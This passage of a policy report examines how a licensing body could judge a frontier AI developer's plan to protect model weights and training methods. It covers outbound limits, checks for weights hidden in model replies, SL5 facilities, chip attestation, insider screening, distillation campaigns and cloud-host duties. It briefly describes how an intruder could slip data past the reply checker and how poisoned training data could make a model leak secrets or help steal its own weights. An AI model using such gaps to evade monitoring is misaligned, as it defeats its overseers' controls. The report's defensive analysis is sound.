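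Spare capacity matters more than the limit itself when a thief wants to avoid disrupting customers. In a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a reader asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. If the applicant's limit is 1 megabyte per second and genuine replies use 0.6, the thief has only 0.4 left, and stealing 2 terabytes would take 58 days. The reviewer should therefore ask for expected hourly traffic as well as the limit.

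A company can set a lower limit on outgoing data if it sends less out of the enclave. The standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a reply leaves, or sending out only summaries of results. Companies can also compress replies, since ordinary language compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models answer only very short questions from a weaker model outside the enclave. This would allow an extremely low limit, but the weaker model would write the full replies that customers read.

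An air gap around the whole network avoids the problem by excluding outside customers. Thiergart, who leads the task force, asked in a talk ten months before the standard appeared whether companies could keep running inference at all at SL5 (*Security*, 2025). If the licensing body requires SL5, the applicant should have to explain which model its customers will use, since that may not be the model it is asking to train.

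### Checking that replies are genuine

The spare-capacity calculation assumes that genuine replies contain no hidden data, but an intruder who controlled the server producing them might hide pieces of the weights inside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a *seed*, so anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same reply. In the proposed scheme, the company logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate, trusted server repeats the calculation for a random selection of replies. If a reply contains tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to produce if run as logged, the system flags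 it for investigation. Checking a finished reply takes much less computing than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

The match is not quite exact because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the researchers' experiments, this rounding could change the choice at about 2% of tokens. The checker has to tolerate such differences, which an intruder could exploit to some extent.

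Rinberg and colleagues measured that room by running four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 real user prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many different tokens the checker would have accepted at each position, instead of testing particular attacks. This count gives an upper bound on the information any attacker could pass unnoticed. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the bound was less than 0.5% of what unchecked replies could carry, so a theft through this channel would take at least 200 times as long as it would without the checker.

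For the applicant, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from the 2.3 days in the table to about 15 months, assuming a limit of 1 megabyte per second and tenfold compression in both cases. The estimate is rough because nobody measured the bound on a 2-trillion-parameter model, and it holds only if everything leaving the enclave is a reply that the system might check.

Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract, but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If 1% of tokens raised false alarms, a typical 500-token reply would contain about five, whereas at 0.01% only about one reply in twenty would contain any. A security team that gets five false alarms per reply will soon stop reading them, so an applicant that proposes this method should report the rate on its own model.

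The scheme also depends on the checking server being honest, the logs being complete, and the attacker being unable to control the seeds or predict which replies the server will check. If those conditions hold and 1% of replies carry stolen data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of those replies.

A reviewer should ask who runs the checking server and whether the same administrators control the server it checks. If they do, one compromised account could defeat both. The method also doesn't protect against stolen backups, disks or laptops, and the researchers say it isn't enough on its own.

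### The building

Software defences do little to protect the weights if a visitor can walk up to the machines. The standard bases its building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, and windows are prohibited except where safety codes require them. Entrances must have two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorised person in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Where the rules allow material to be left out in the room, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

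Computers also give off faint radio signals, and a capable agency may be able to recover information from them at a distance. The standard therefore requires shielding around the rooms, clean power supplies, and shielded cabinets for machines in the enclave. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Data cables that leave the protected area must run through hardened, alarmed pipes. US government rules require such pipes only for unencrypted traffic, but the standard also requires them for encrypted traffic from the enclave.

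The standard calls for fewer of the building rules if the applicant is defending only against theft of the weights than if it is also defending against sabotage and theft of its methods. The applicant should state in the plan which threats it covers, because a licensing body that also cares about protecting methods will want the longer list of rules.

The applicant will rent space in a building that the host designed for ordinary customers. The reviewer should ask for drawings that show every pipe, duct and cable entering the protected rooms, and for a list of the power, cooling and fire systems those rooms share with other tenants. The task force hasn't settled how separate those systems must be, or whether an enclave needs its own cabinet, room or building. Guards, cameras and badge readers are normal in a commercial data centre, so listing them in the plan doesn't show extra protection.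 The standard lets a company's own security chief certify its building, but the task force questions how much assurance that gives.

### Inside the chips

Encryption protects data on a disk or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. In an ordinary server, the main processor can read the AI chip's memory, so an intruder who controls the processor's software may be able to copy the weights from there. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The hardware sets aside memory that other software can't read, and the chip decrypts the weights only inside that memory and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it out. The standard also requires encryption on the links between AI chips, since a large model is spread across many of them.

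The owner of the weights still needs evidence that the machine at the other end is a real chip with its protections on, which *hardware attestation* provides. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the basic software it loads and signs the result with a protected key. A remote computer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with an approved list, and releases the key to the weights only if both are correct. Altered software would produce a different fingerprint, so the remote computer would withhold the key.

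A correct attestation shows which chip is running and what it loaded, but not that the approved software is free of flaws or that nobody has opened the chip and attached a probe. A check at start-up is also weak evidence of the chip's state three months into a run. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, therefore includes guidance on repeating the check and on applying it to AI chips. The reviewer should ask how often the applicant will repeat the check and what happens to a chip that fails. If the chip stays in the run while somebody investigates, the check records the failure without protecting the weights.

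The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* identifies three gaps in current commercial chips:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. The standard wants the AI chip to enforce both itself, so that a compromised processor can't weaken them.
- Manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks, which are exactly what a state agency with an insider might attempt.
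- The chips check whether each operation is permitted, but nothing stops an intruder from combining permitted operations to get data out.

For the third gap, the task force sees promise in a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. The alternative is to allow only large, pre-checked blocks of operations. This requires no help from the manufacturer but makes the applicant's software harder to write. The task force does not yet know whether either would work for ordinary training.

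Confidential computing is still useful. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists it among basic protections for AI systems, and it forces an attacker to do something harder than reading ordinary memory. But "our chips support confidential computing" is a weak answer, because the feature may not be switched on. A better plan would confirm that the protections will be on throughout the run, state how much they slow it, and include test results from a sample of delivered chips. The standard requires such a sample. Testers should confirm that the main processor can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

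### The people with access

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by how close each job comes to the weights and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter protected rooms unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval.

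The second person probably helps more than the form. At the same one-in-a-thousand chance per person, there is a 26% chance each year that at least one of the applicant's 300 people would help a thief, but only about a 4% chance that at least two would. Cutting the number of people with access to 20 would lower the chance of a willing pair to about 0.02%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a state agency that has recruited one employee will try to recruit the right second one. Even so, reducing the number of people with access seems a better use of the first year than interviewing all 300.

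The reviewer should ask for a list of jobs that need direct access to the weights, with a reason for each, and should check that software enforces the two-person rule. The rule is only a formality if the second person is always the first person's subordinate, or can approve requests from a phone without reading them.

A company vetting its own staff can't search intelligence files, and some places restrict how it may monitor them. The June revision of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* therefore offers two routes, a formal partnership with a government or the five private levels, and describes the first as providing the strongest assurance. Just Security reports that a US presidential memorandum in June 2026 listed help with vetting among the forms of support for willing AI companies. But an applicant's staff may come from many countries, and the task force hasn't decided how to screen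 people who aren't US citizens as rigorously as those who are. The standard also counts a developer's own AI agents as possible insiders, although this version includes no measures specific to them.

### Suppliers and training data

An attacker who tampers with equipment before delivery can avoid most of the defences described so far. The standard's measures against this are largely established government practice. The applicant keeps a list of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, extends its security requirements to their subcontractors, buys from more than one source where it can, and inspects critical parts, with X-rays if necessary. Buying from more than one source may be impractical for frontier AI chips, in which case the standard calls for other safeguards.

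Hardware can be tampered with in transit, so buying only from reputable manufacturers isn't enough. The reviewer could pick one component, such as a network card, and ask the applicant to trace it from the factory to the rack. If nobody can say where it was for two weeks of the journey, the supplier list probably does little to protect the hardware.

The standard also treats outside data as a supply. Text from the internet may contain material planted to make a model misbehave later, and a model that helps to run its own data centre could then help a thief steal its weights. New data must wait in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and people review some or all of what the system flags. But the task force says the best current screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers, so the reviewer should trust an applicant that admits this limit more than one that claims to detect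 all planted data. Detecting all of it would take a major scientific discovery, and an applicant that claims to do so without one doesn't understand the problem.

### What the reviewer can settle before training

The task force chose its 43 controls because companies can't add them quickly. Builders need to include shielding in the design. Chip designers have to add security features before they finalise a chip for manufacture, so a buyer must make its requests years ahead. Vetting staff takes time too, and Thiergart has called the US government's clearance process too slow for the industry. The reviewer can examine evidence of all this work before training starts, such as construction drawings, purchase contracts, chip test results and screening records.

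Other parts of the plan will be provisional. The applicant knows how many parameters the model will have, but not how far a thief could compress it or how much text customers will want. Engineers will change the approved software throughout the run. The chips can't produce attestations for the run until it begins, and problems with the two-person rule may not appear until a deadline approaches. The reviewer can approve a method and a maximum for these parts, such as a limit of 1 megabyte per second that the applicant may lower but not raise, and check the parts again during the run.

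The outbound limit is an exception, because the applicant can test it before there are any weights to steal. The applicant could put a 2-terabyte file of random numbers in the enclave and ask an authorised team to get it out. Random numbers don't compress, so the team would have to move the whole file.

There is no known finished example of the whole design. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, wrote in a 2025 essay for IFP, an American think tank, that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the strongest states. He proposed starting with small pilot sites for inference before attempting training. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. The task force's target date is still more than a year away, so an applicant that claims in December 2026 to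 meet SL5 for a training run should not expect to be believed.

SL4 is harder to judge. Suppose the applicant wants to start in nine months, in the host's existing building and with chips already on sale. By then it could plausibly create an enclave, install the outbound limit, introduce the two-person rule and cut the access list. It could not redesign the chips, and shielding the building might take longer. The reviewer might accept the chips if the applicant made up for their weakness against physical attack with much tighter control of the room. Security would then depend more on the building and the few people allowed inside, so the reviewer should check both before approving the run.

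## Judging protection of algorithmic secrets

Many of the defences in the applicant's plan work because the weights are one enormous file. A limit on outgoing data that would delay theft of the weights for months would not stop someone from sending out a page of notes on how to train the model. The page takes up about 3 kilobytes and would transfer in a fraction of a second. A thief could also memorise the notes and avoid using the network.

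Algorithmic secrets are hard to protect partly because of their size, but also because researchers need to know them to do their jobs. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods end up in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND study calls these secrets *algorithmic insights*, think isolating them completely may be impossible. They also found no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to guard. Few people could memorise a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a compact idea. Experts at RAND's workshop said an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

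To use a stolen method, a thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them. Secrets are therefore most attractive to rival developers and to states with their own AI programmes.

### RAND's five levels for secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists through a workshop in May 2025, worksheets and interviews. They listed 44 routes to a company's secrets, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are:

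- former employees
- *elicitation*, which means drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- devices hidden inside the building
- looking over someone's shoulder
- training data planted so that a model later copies secrets to a less protected place

The specialists thought even an amateur could succeed through several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The specialists worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely at conferences.

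The researchers then defined five *insight security levels* (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A company also needs suitable protection for its weights, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

To illustrate the levels, the researchers imagine a company that has a recipe for training models with much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

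| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | What Dr Chen gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Intrusion detection, monitoring software on key computers | The whole recipe, from an internal repository |
| ISL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | A summary from the recipe team's leader |
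| ISL3 | Crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel rules, checks on publications | A similar summary, approved by two people and marked so that a leak can be traced to her |
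| ISL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority state operations (OC5) | Isolated buildings, security-cleared staff, no remote work, possibly housing on site | A summary carried over by hand, from people whose names she doesn't know |

The biggest change comes at ISL3, where software enforces the boundary on Dr Chen's access, which at ISL2 depends on one team leader's judgement. An insider who requests material from one compartment after another also triggers an alert. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ISL3 is within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do, but that ISL4 and ISL5 would require a fundamentally different way of working.

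The specialists mostly agreed about the first two levels and the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some specialists from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought they were essential for protecting against states. Only one of the 20 specialists had expertise in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how thieves might operate than about how much the restrictions would slow researchers down.

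The researchers don't rank the measures within a level or say which secrets deserve which level, so a licensing body would have to decide both. They also concede that even at ISL4 a company would struggle to detect an employee planted by a foreign agency; compartments only limit how much that person can learn.

### Questions for the applicant

The reviewer should first ask which secrets matter. A good answer is a list of perhaps ten methods rather than a claim that everything is confidential, because staff soon stop taking such a broad rule seriously. For each method, the applicant would estimate how much computing it saves or what ability it adds, and say where staff have recorded it. The applicant would also judge whether outsiders could infer the method from the model's behaviour and how soon competitors will find it for themselves. The applicant can do this without explaining how any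 method works, which limits the damage if the reviewer's own files leak.

The next question is who knows each method. The applicant's list of 300 people isn't enough to establish this, because it covers access to the weights and the systems that hold them. It includes a technician who replaces disks and may know none of the methods, but it may omit an executive who has learned several from the slides.

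Suppose that 200 of the 300 people are researchers and engineers who need the secrets, and the other 100 do not need them. At the same one-in-a-thousand chance per person as before, there is an 18% chance each year that at least one of the 200 would help a thief. A two-person rule greatly reduces this risk for weights, but it does little for methods because one person can describe a method alone.

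Dividing the work helps more. The applicant could split the 200 people into five groups of 40, with only 12 people knowing enough about all five groups' work to rebuild the model. There would still be an 18% chance that somebody is willing to leak something, but most leaks would reveal only one group's methods. The chance that at least one of the 12 is willing is about 1.2%. The real risk from these 12 is higher, because a competent intelligence agency would work out who they are and concentrate on them.

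The reviewer should also ask what the company's AI coding assistant can read. If it has access to all the code, an engineer in one group can ask it about another group's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers found a flaw in the assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract private source code. ISL4 forbids assistants that send code to outside vendors, but an in-house assistant with unrestricted access would also let engineers get around the compartments.

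Algorithmic secrets are hardest to protect when staff leave. If 15% of the 200 leave each year, after two years about 60 former employees know some of the methods, which is more people than any one group contains. ISL2 calls for the company to cancel departing employees' access, recover its devices, confirm that they have deleted company data from personal accounts, and remind them of their legal obligations. But former employees still remember what they learned, and may not realise that some of it is secret.

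A good exit interview would therefore use the list of ten methods to tell departing employees which methods remain confidential and until when. It would also tell them that they may use their general skills anywhere. The company could also keep the 12 best-informed people on full pay for six months before they join a competitor. In the past, the computing needed for a given performance halved every eight months. At that rate, a method that halves training costs gives a lead of about eight months, most of which would pass during the six-month delay. A longer ban would be harder on the employee and perhaps useless, since some jurisdictions, such as California, generally refuse to enforce bans on joining a competitor.

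RAND's researchers accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its methods. It seems reasonable to require ISL3 for the ten listed methods and ISL2 for the applicant's other unpublished work, even if its weights need SL4. The licensing body should then admit that a determined state could probably obtain the methods. Requiring ISL4 would mean controlling the travel, publications and personal relationships of many of the 200 people, and competitors may discover the methods within a year or two anyway.

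### Distillation

Even if a company guards every document, a rival could use distillation to copy much of what the company's model can do, because the rival needs only that model's answers to train its own. Answers that include the model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the American law and security publication Lawfare. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries. At 2 kilobytes per reply, 16 million replies total 32 gigabytes, less than 2% of the size of the applicant's weights. An outbound limit of 1 megabyte per second would let them through in about nine hours. Limits on individual accounts may not help much either, because 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a legitimate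 customer might also reach.

The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set out their September accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said the companies obtained their billions of tokens through millions of requests. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, used resellers that hide users' identities, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. Moonshot AI allegedly used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

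NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it used, and those came out in August and September 2025, so some details may be wrong. It is also unclear how much the copying achieves. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, according to a White House memo in April, the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. Axios' account of the same memo says they only appear to match American models, at a fraction of the cost. Whoever trains the copy can also leave out the original's safeguards.

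China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), gives the ministry's argument that distillation is a common, neutral technique and that American companies have also used it on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold talks. The foreign ministry also rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

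The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. The United States objects to fake accounts, evasion and broken terms of use. The Chinese commerce ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address these objections. A licensing body with both countries as members would have to decide whether, and under what conditions, training on a competitor's outputs breaks its rules.

Distillation belongs under a separate condition on how the applicant serves customers. The three agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Altering answers could harm honest customers, since a safety researcher who runs thousands of automated tests may look much like a distiller. The reviewer should ask how the applicant would tell the two apart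 and how a customer could appeal. Monitoring accounts will not catch a rival that buys other customers' saved conversations, a route that Martindale (2026) calls elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

### Whether a licence should require secrecy at all

Companies already have commercial reasons to keep valuable methods secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether a licence should also require them to, and call the choice between spreading such methods and controlling them "highly contested".

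One reason to impose a duty of secrecy is that leaked methods can let developers avoid licensing. Suppose a licensing body requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If a method that cuts the necessary computing by three quarters leaks, anyone can use 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would otherwise have needed 10^26, without applying for a licence. The body could lower its threshold, but it would have to know about the leak and then supervise many more developers. Small teams can also apply some methods cheaply to models that anyone can download, without a large training run. A company will tend to spend too little on protecting its methods, because it bears only part of the harm if somebody uses them to build a dangerous model.

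Opponents can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of a secret that would have given a thief a lasting advantage. But researchers published the idea in 2017, and it became a standard way to make models follow instructions and behave acceptably. A secrecy rule at the time might well have covered it, leaving other developers with models that were harder to control. The same methods often make a model both more useful and safer, and outside researchers can't check a safety technique that is kept secret.

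Protecting algorithmic secrets also restricts staff more than protecting weights does. A company can protect weights by keeping most staff away from one file, but to protect methods it has to control what staff say, publish and do. Strict compartments can hide a reckless project from the colleagues most likely to object. Secrecy could also weaken the licensing body, which can't tell that its compute threshold is out of date if every improvement in efficiency is secret.

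The two sides disagree partly about how long secrets last. If competitors usually rediscover a method within months, forced secrecy imposes a heavy burden for a short delay. If a few methods stay exclusive for years and would let many unlicensed developers catch up, guarding those few is worth considerable inconvenience. Nobody has good figures, since the companies that could supply them keep the relevant methods secret.

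A duty to prevent theft also makes sense only alongside some limit on publication, because the public gains little from forcing the applicant to guard a method it is free to publish. That is a reason to keep the duty narrow. The licence could cover only listed methods that would save a great deal of computing or add a dangerous ability to public models, and each entry could expire after a year unless the body renewed it. The applicant would have to tell the body how much computing each method saves, and could publish safety techniques unless the body objected for a stated reason. Staff would be free to take any concern to the body, whatever confidentiality agreements they had signed.

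## Dividing duties between developer and cloud host

The applicant's weights are no safer than the least secure party that can reach them. The applicant can choose and monitor its own staff, but its weights will be stored in another company's building. The host's employees will repair and update the servers and run the network between them. If one of those employees can reach the weights, a thief can bribe that person and bypass the applicant's defences.

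Model weights are usually a little less safe than the weaker of the two parties would make them on its own, because the applicant and the cloud host each add risk. Suppose the chance of theft is 2% through the applicant and 10% through the host. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. Halving the applicant's risk, at great expense, would lower the total only to 10.9%, while halving the host's would lower it to 6.9%.

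A host that decided to steal the weights itself would also be hard to place on RAND's scale, because it would have an insider's access and at least the money and skill of a crime syndicate.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which accused the company of probably breaking a security promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) then in force. Anthropic had promised that models under its ASL-3 standard would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and had listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers (Habryka, 2025).

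Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude in many regions, and inferred that copies of the weights sit in their ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take them. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled and read the weights from the machine's memory. The policy exempted about ten non-state groups capable of novel attacks using zero-days, but Habryka thought a host with physical access wouldn't need zero-days.

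Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment, with no exceptions for the named hosts, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether the protections would hold even against a host's senior executives. Clinton answered that a May 2025 change to the policy dealt with this concern. The change excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the protections had to stop.

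That answer depends on who counts as an insider. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own employees. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thought it naturally covered anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them. Habryka had expected the exemption to cover 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He later said that Anthropic still had to stop any host's employee who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access. He had the impression that it could, though he wasn't familiar with all the details.

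Motive is the weakest part of Habryka's case. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose far more than that customer's business, and he estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He was also judging the hosts' defences from outside. But his reading of the promise was reasonable, and Anthropic's two replies did not fit together well, because there is no need to exclude a host's executives if the protections stop them.

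Anthropic's current policy doesn't settle the matter. The May 2025 version required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no such clause, although Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still aimed to stop corporate espionage and excluded sophisticated insiders. It defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, without specifying their employer. A licence could avoid the argument by dropping the word "insider" and listing the people covered according to what they can access.

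### Controls a customer inherits

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under the *shared-responsibility model*. The host protects the building, the machines and the software that divides machines among customers. The customer decides who may use its accounts, configures the services it rents and protects its own data. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines has to maintain the operating system, while one that rents a finished application leaves nearly everything below its own accounts to the host.

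FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, makes this division explicit. An independent assessor examines a cloud service against controls drawn from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the SL5 standard, and federal agencies can reuse that assessment. A company that builds a product on an authorised service can also *inherit* controls, which means relying on the host's assessed measures without proving them again. For example, the company needn't show that the data centre has guards. Other controls are shared, as when the host supplies a tool for creating accounts and the customer decides who gets one. A customer responsibility matrix records which controls the customer must carry out wholly or in part.

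Inheritance would save a licensing body a lot of work, since one host may serve several applicants. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying data centres in advance, which would have a similar effect. But an inherited control carries all the limits of the original assessment. FedRAMP's strictest standard baseline is for sensitive but unclassified government data, and meeting it doesn't show that a host could stop an OC4 operation aimed at a single 2-terabyte file. An authorisation also covers only particular services, which may not include a newly built AI cluster. For each inherited control, the reviewer should ask which building the assessor examined, when, and with what attacker in mind.

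Hosts can offer stronger separation to customers that need it. Anthropic serves government versions of Claude from Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has at least a Secret clearance and works on an accredited network. Anthropic reported that it did not monitor usage there, so a developer may know less about its model in the most secure data centres than in ordinary ones.

### Duties that fall between the two companies

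A matrix written for an ordinary business customer can leave important duties vague when the customer is training a frontier model. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and controls its parts, is one example. Many servers contain a small management computer that stays on when the server is off and lets staff reinstall the server remotely. The host normally controls it. If the host updates the firmware on 500 servers overnight without telling the applicant, the servers' fingerprints will change, they will fail hardware attestation, and the training run will stop. An engineer under pressure to restart it may add the new fingerprints to the approved list without knowing what the update contains.

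The host's administrators may have power over the weights without appearing on the applicant's list of 300 people. Depending on the service, an administrator might copy a virtual disk, move a job to another machine or unlock an account. The applicant can require two of its employees to approve any access to the weights, but this does little against someone who controls the system that enforces the rule. One control in Anthropic's risk report depends on the host in this way. The company uses the cloud's own policy tools to prevent staff from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

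Repairs bring more people into the server room. If the applicant uses 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, and each server needs hands-on repair once a year, technicians will open about seven servers a day, or about 800 during a four-month run. An escort can watch a technician swap a network card but probably can't tell whether someone has tampered with the new one. Someone also has to destroy the disks that technicians remove, and the developer and cloud host may each assume that the other is doing it.

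Who manages the network switches also matters. Engineers can set a switch to copy all the traffic on one connection to another, which helps them find faults. If the host manages the switches inside the weight enclave and the traffic is unencrypted, its staff could use this setting to collect weights passing between chips. The limit on outbound traffic would still slow the theft, unless the staff could also connect a cable that bypassed it.

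Backups are easy to forget because a storage service makes them automatically. Cloud services commonly keep several copies of a file, and some retain deleted files for a while so that customers can recover them. Three copies of each of 40 checkpoints would make 120 files to protect, perhaps at more than one site. The applicant could delete a checkpoint and tell the reviewer in good faith that it was gone while the host still had a copy.

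### Three ways to license two companies

The licensing body could license only the developer and hold it responsible for everything the host does. It could also license the two companies separately, or require a joint application with a matrix that assigns every control to one company. These options differ most when weights leak and nobody can establish how.

| Design | Who pays if the cause is clear | Who pays if it is unclear |
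|---|---|---|
| One licence, held by the developer | The developer, which may try to recover the money from the host | The developer |
| Separate licences | Whichever company broke its licence | Possibly neither |
| Joint application with a matrix | The company assigned the control that failed | Both, in shares fixed beforehand |

If only the developer holds a licence, the companies can't blame each other before the licensing body, and the developer has a strong reason to choose its host carefully. But a young company renting from a cloud giant can't insist on inspecting the host's firmware or interviewing its administrators. Cloud contracts also often limit the host's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. A host that risks only a refund has little reason to spend more on security, and the licensing body can't give it orders because it holds no licence.

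Licensing developers and cloud hosts separately would give the approving body authority over both. ControlAI's plan has separate licences for training and compute, and its proposed regulator could also set standards for physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats. The approving body could examine a host once for all its customers, as FedRAMP does.

Separate licences make it hard to assign blame when both companies' failures contribute to a theft. For example, a thief might use an account the developer forgot to close and a management connection the host forgot to disable. Each company could argue that the theft would have failed if the other had done its job. If the body must prove which licensee caused the theft, and can do so in only 40% of cases, a $500 million fine amounts to an expected $200 million per theft. A company could reduce the expected fine further by keeping poor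 records.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a partial precedent for the joint application. It lists security measures for companies that evaluate models and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Assigning a measure to both is reasonable in general guidance, but in a licence it would let each company assume that the other had acted. It is better to split the work into two duties and give each a single owner.

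A joint licence still needs a default rule for unexplained thefts. The companies might each pay half, unless one of them can't produce the logs it had to keep, in which case it would pay the whole amount. This will sometimes punish a company that did nothing wrong, but the rule seems worthwhile because it gives both companies a reason to keep good records and check each other's work.

The best arrangement is probably a joint application from the developer and a host that has already been certified. The certificate would cover measures that are the same for every customer, such as guards and fences, and the matrix would cover everything specific to the training run. A host with plenty of other business may refuse to sign, but if every frontier run needs a licence, it would lose some of the industry's largest customers by refusing.

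### A matrix for the hypothetical applicant

A full matrix for this applicant would have hundreds of entries. These are the ones most likely to cause trouble:

| Duty | Company responsible | What the other company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Control entry to the protected rooms | Host | Applicant supplies and updates the list of authorised people |
| Install firmware updates | Host | Applicant tests and approves each version first |
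| Control the host's administrator accounts | Host | Applicant receives a live copy of the logs |
| Destroy removed disks and other parts | Host | Applicant sends a witness |
| Configure switches inside the enclave | Applicant | Host replaces faulty switches but holds no passwords |
| Maintain the outbound limit | Applicant | Host declares every cable and adds none without approval |
| Delete old checkpoints | Applicant | Host turns off automatic copies and confirms deletion |
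| Hold the encryption keys | Applicant | Host has no access |
| Control contractors who use the model | Applicant | Host blocks connections from unapproved contractors |
| Report government demands for access | Host | Applicant is ready to withhold keys and stop the run |

A company can be responsible for a duty only if it can carry it out. The applicant can't be responsible for the switches if the host's staff can log in and change them, so the reviewer should test whether the host's passwords work on the switches. The outbound limit is harder to assign because the applicant can maintain the device that enforces it but must rely on the host's account of the cables. The reviewer should check that account against the building drawings.

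The final row is the most difficult because the host is subject to another state's law. That state's government could order the host to hand over stored files or admit government officers, and could forbid it from telling the applicant. A licence wouldn't cancel the order, and employees who refused might face prosecution. If the host's parent company is based in a third country, that country's government may also have a claim. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad.

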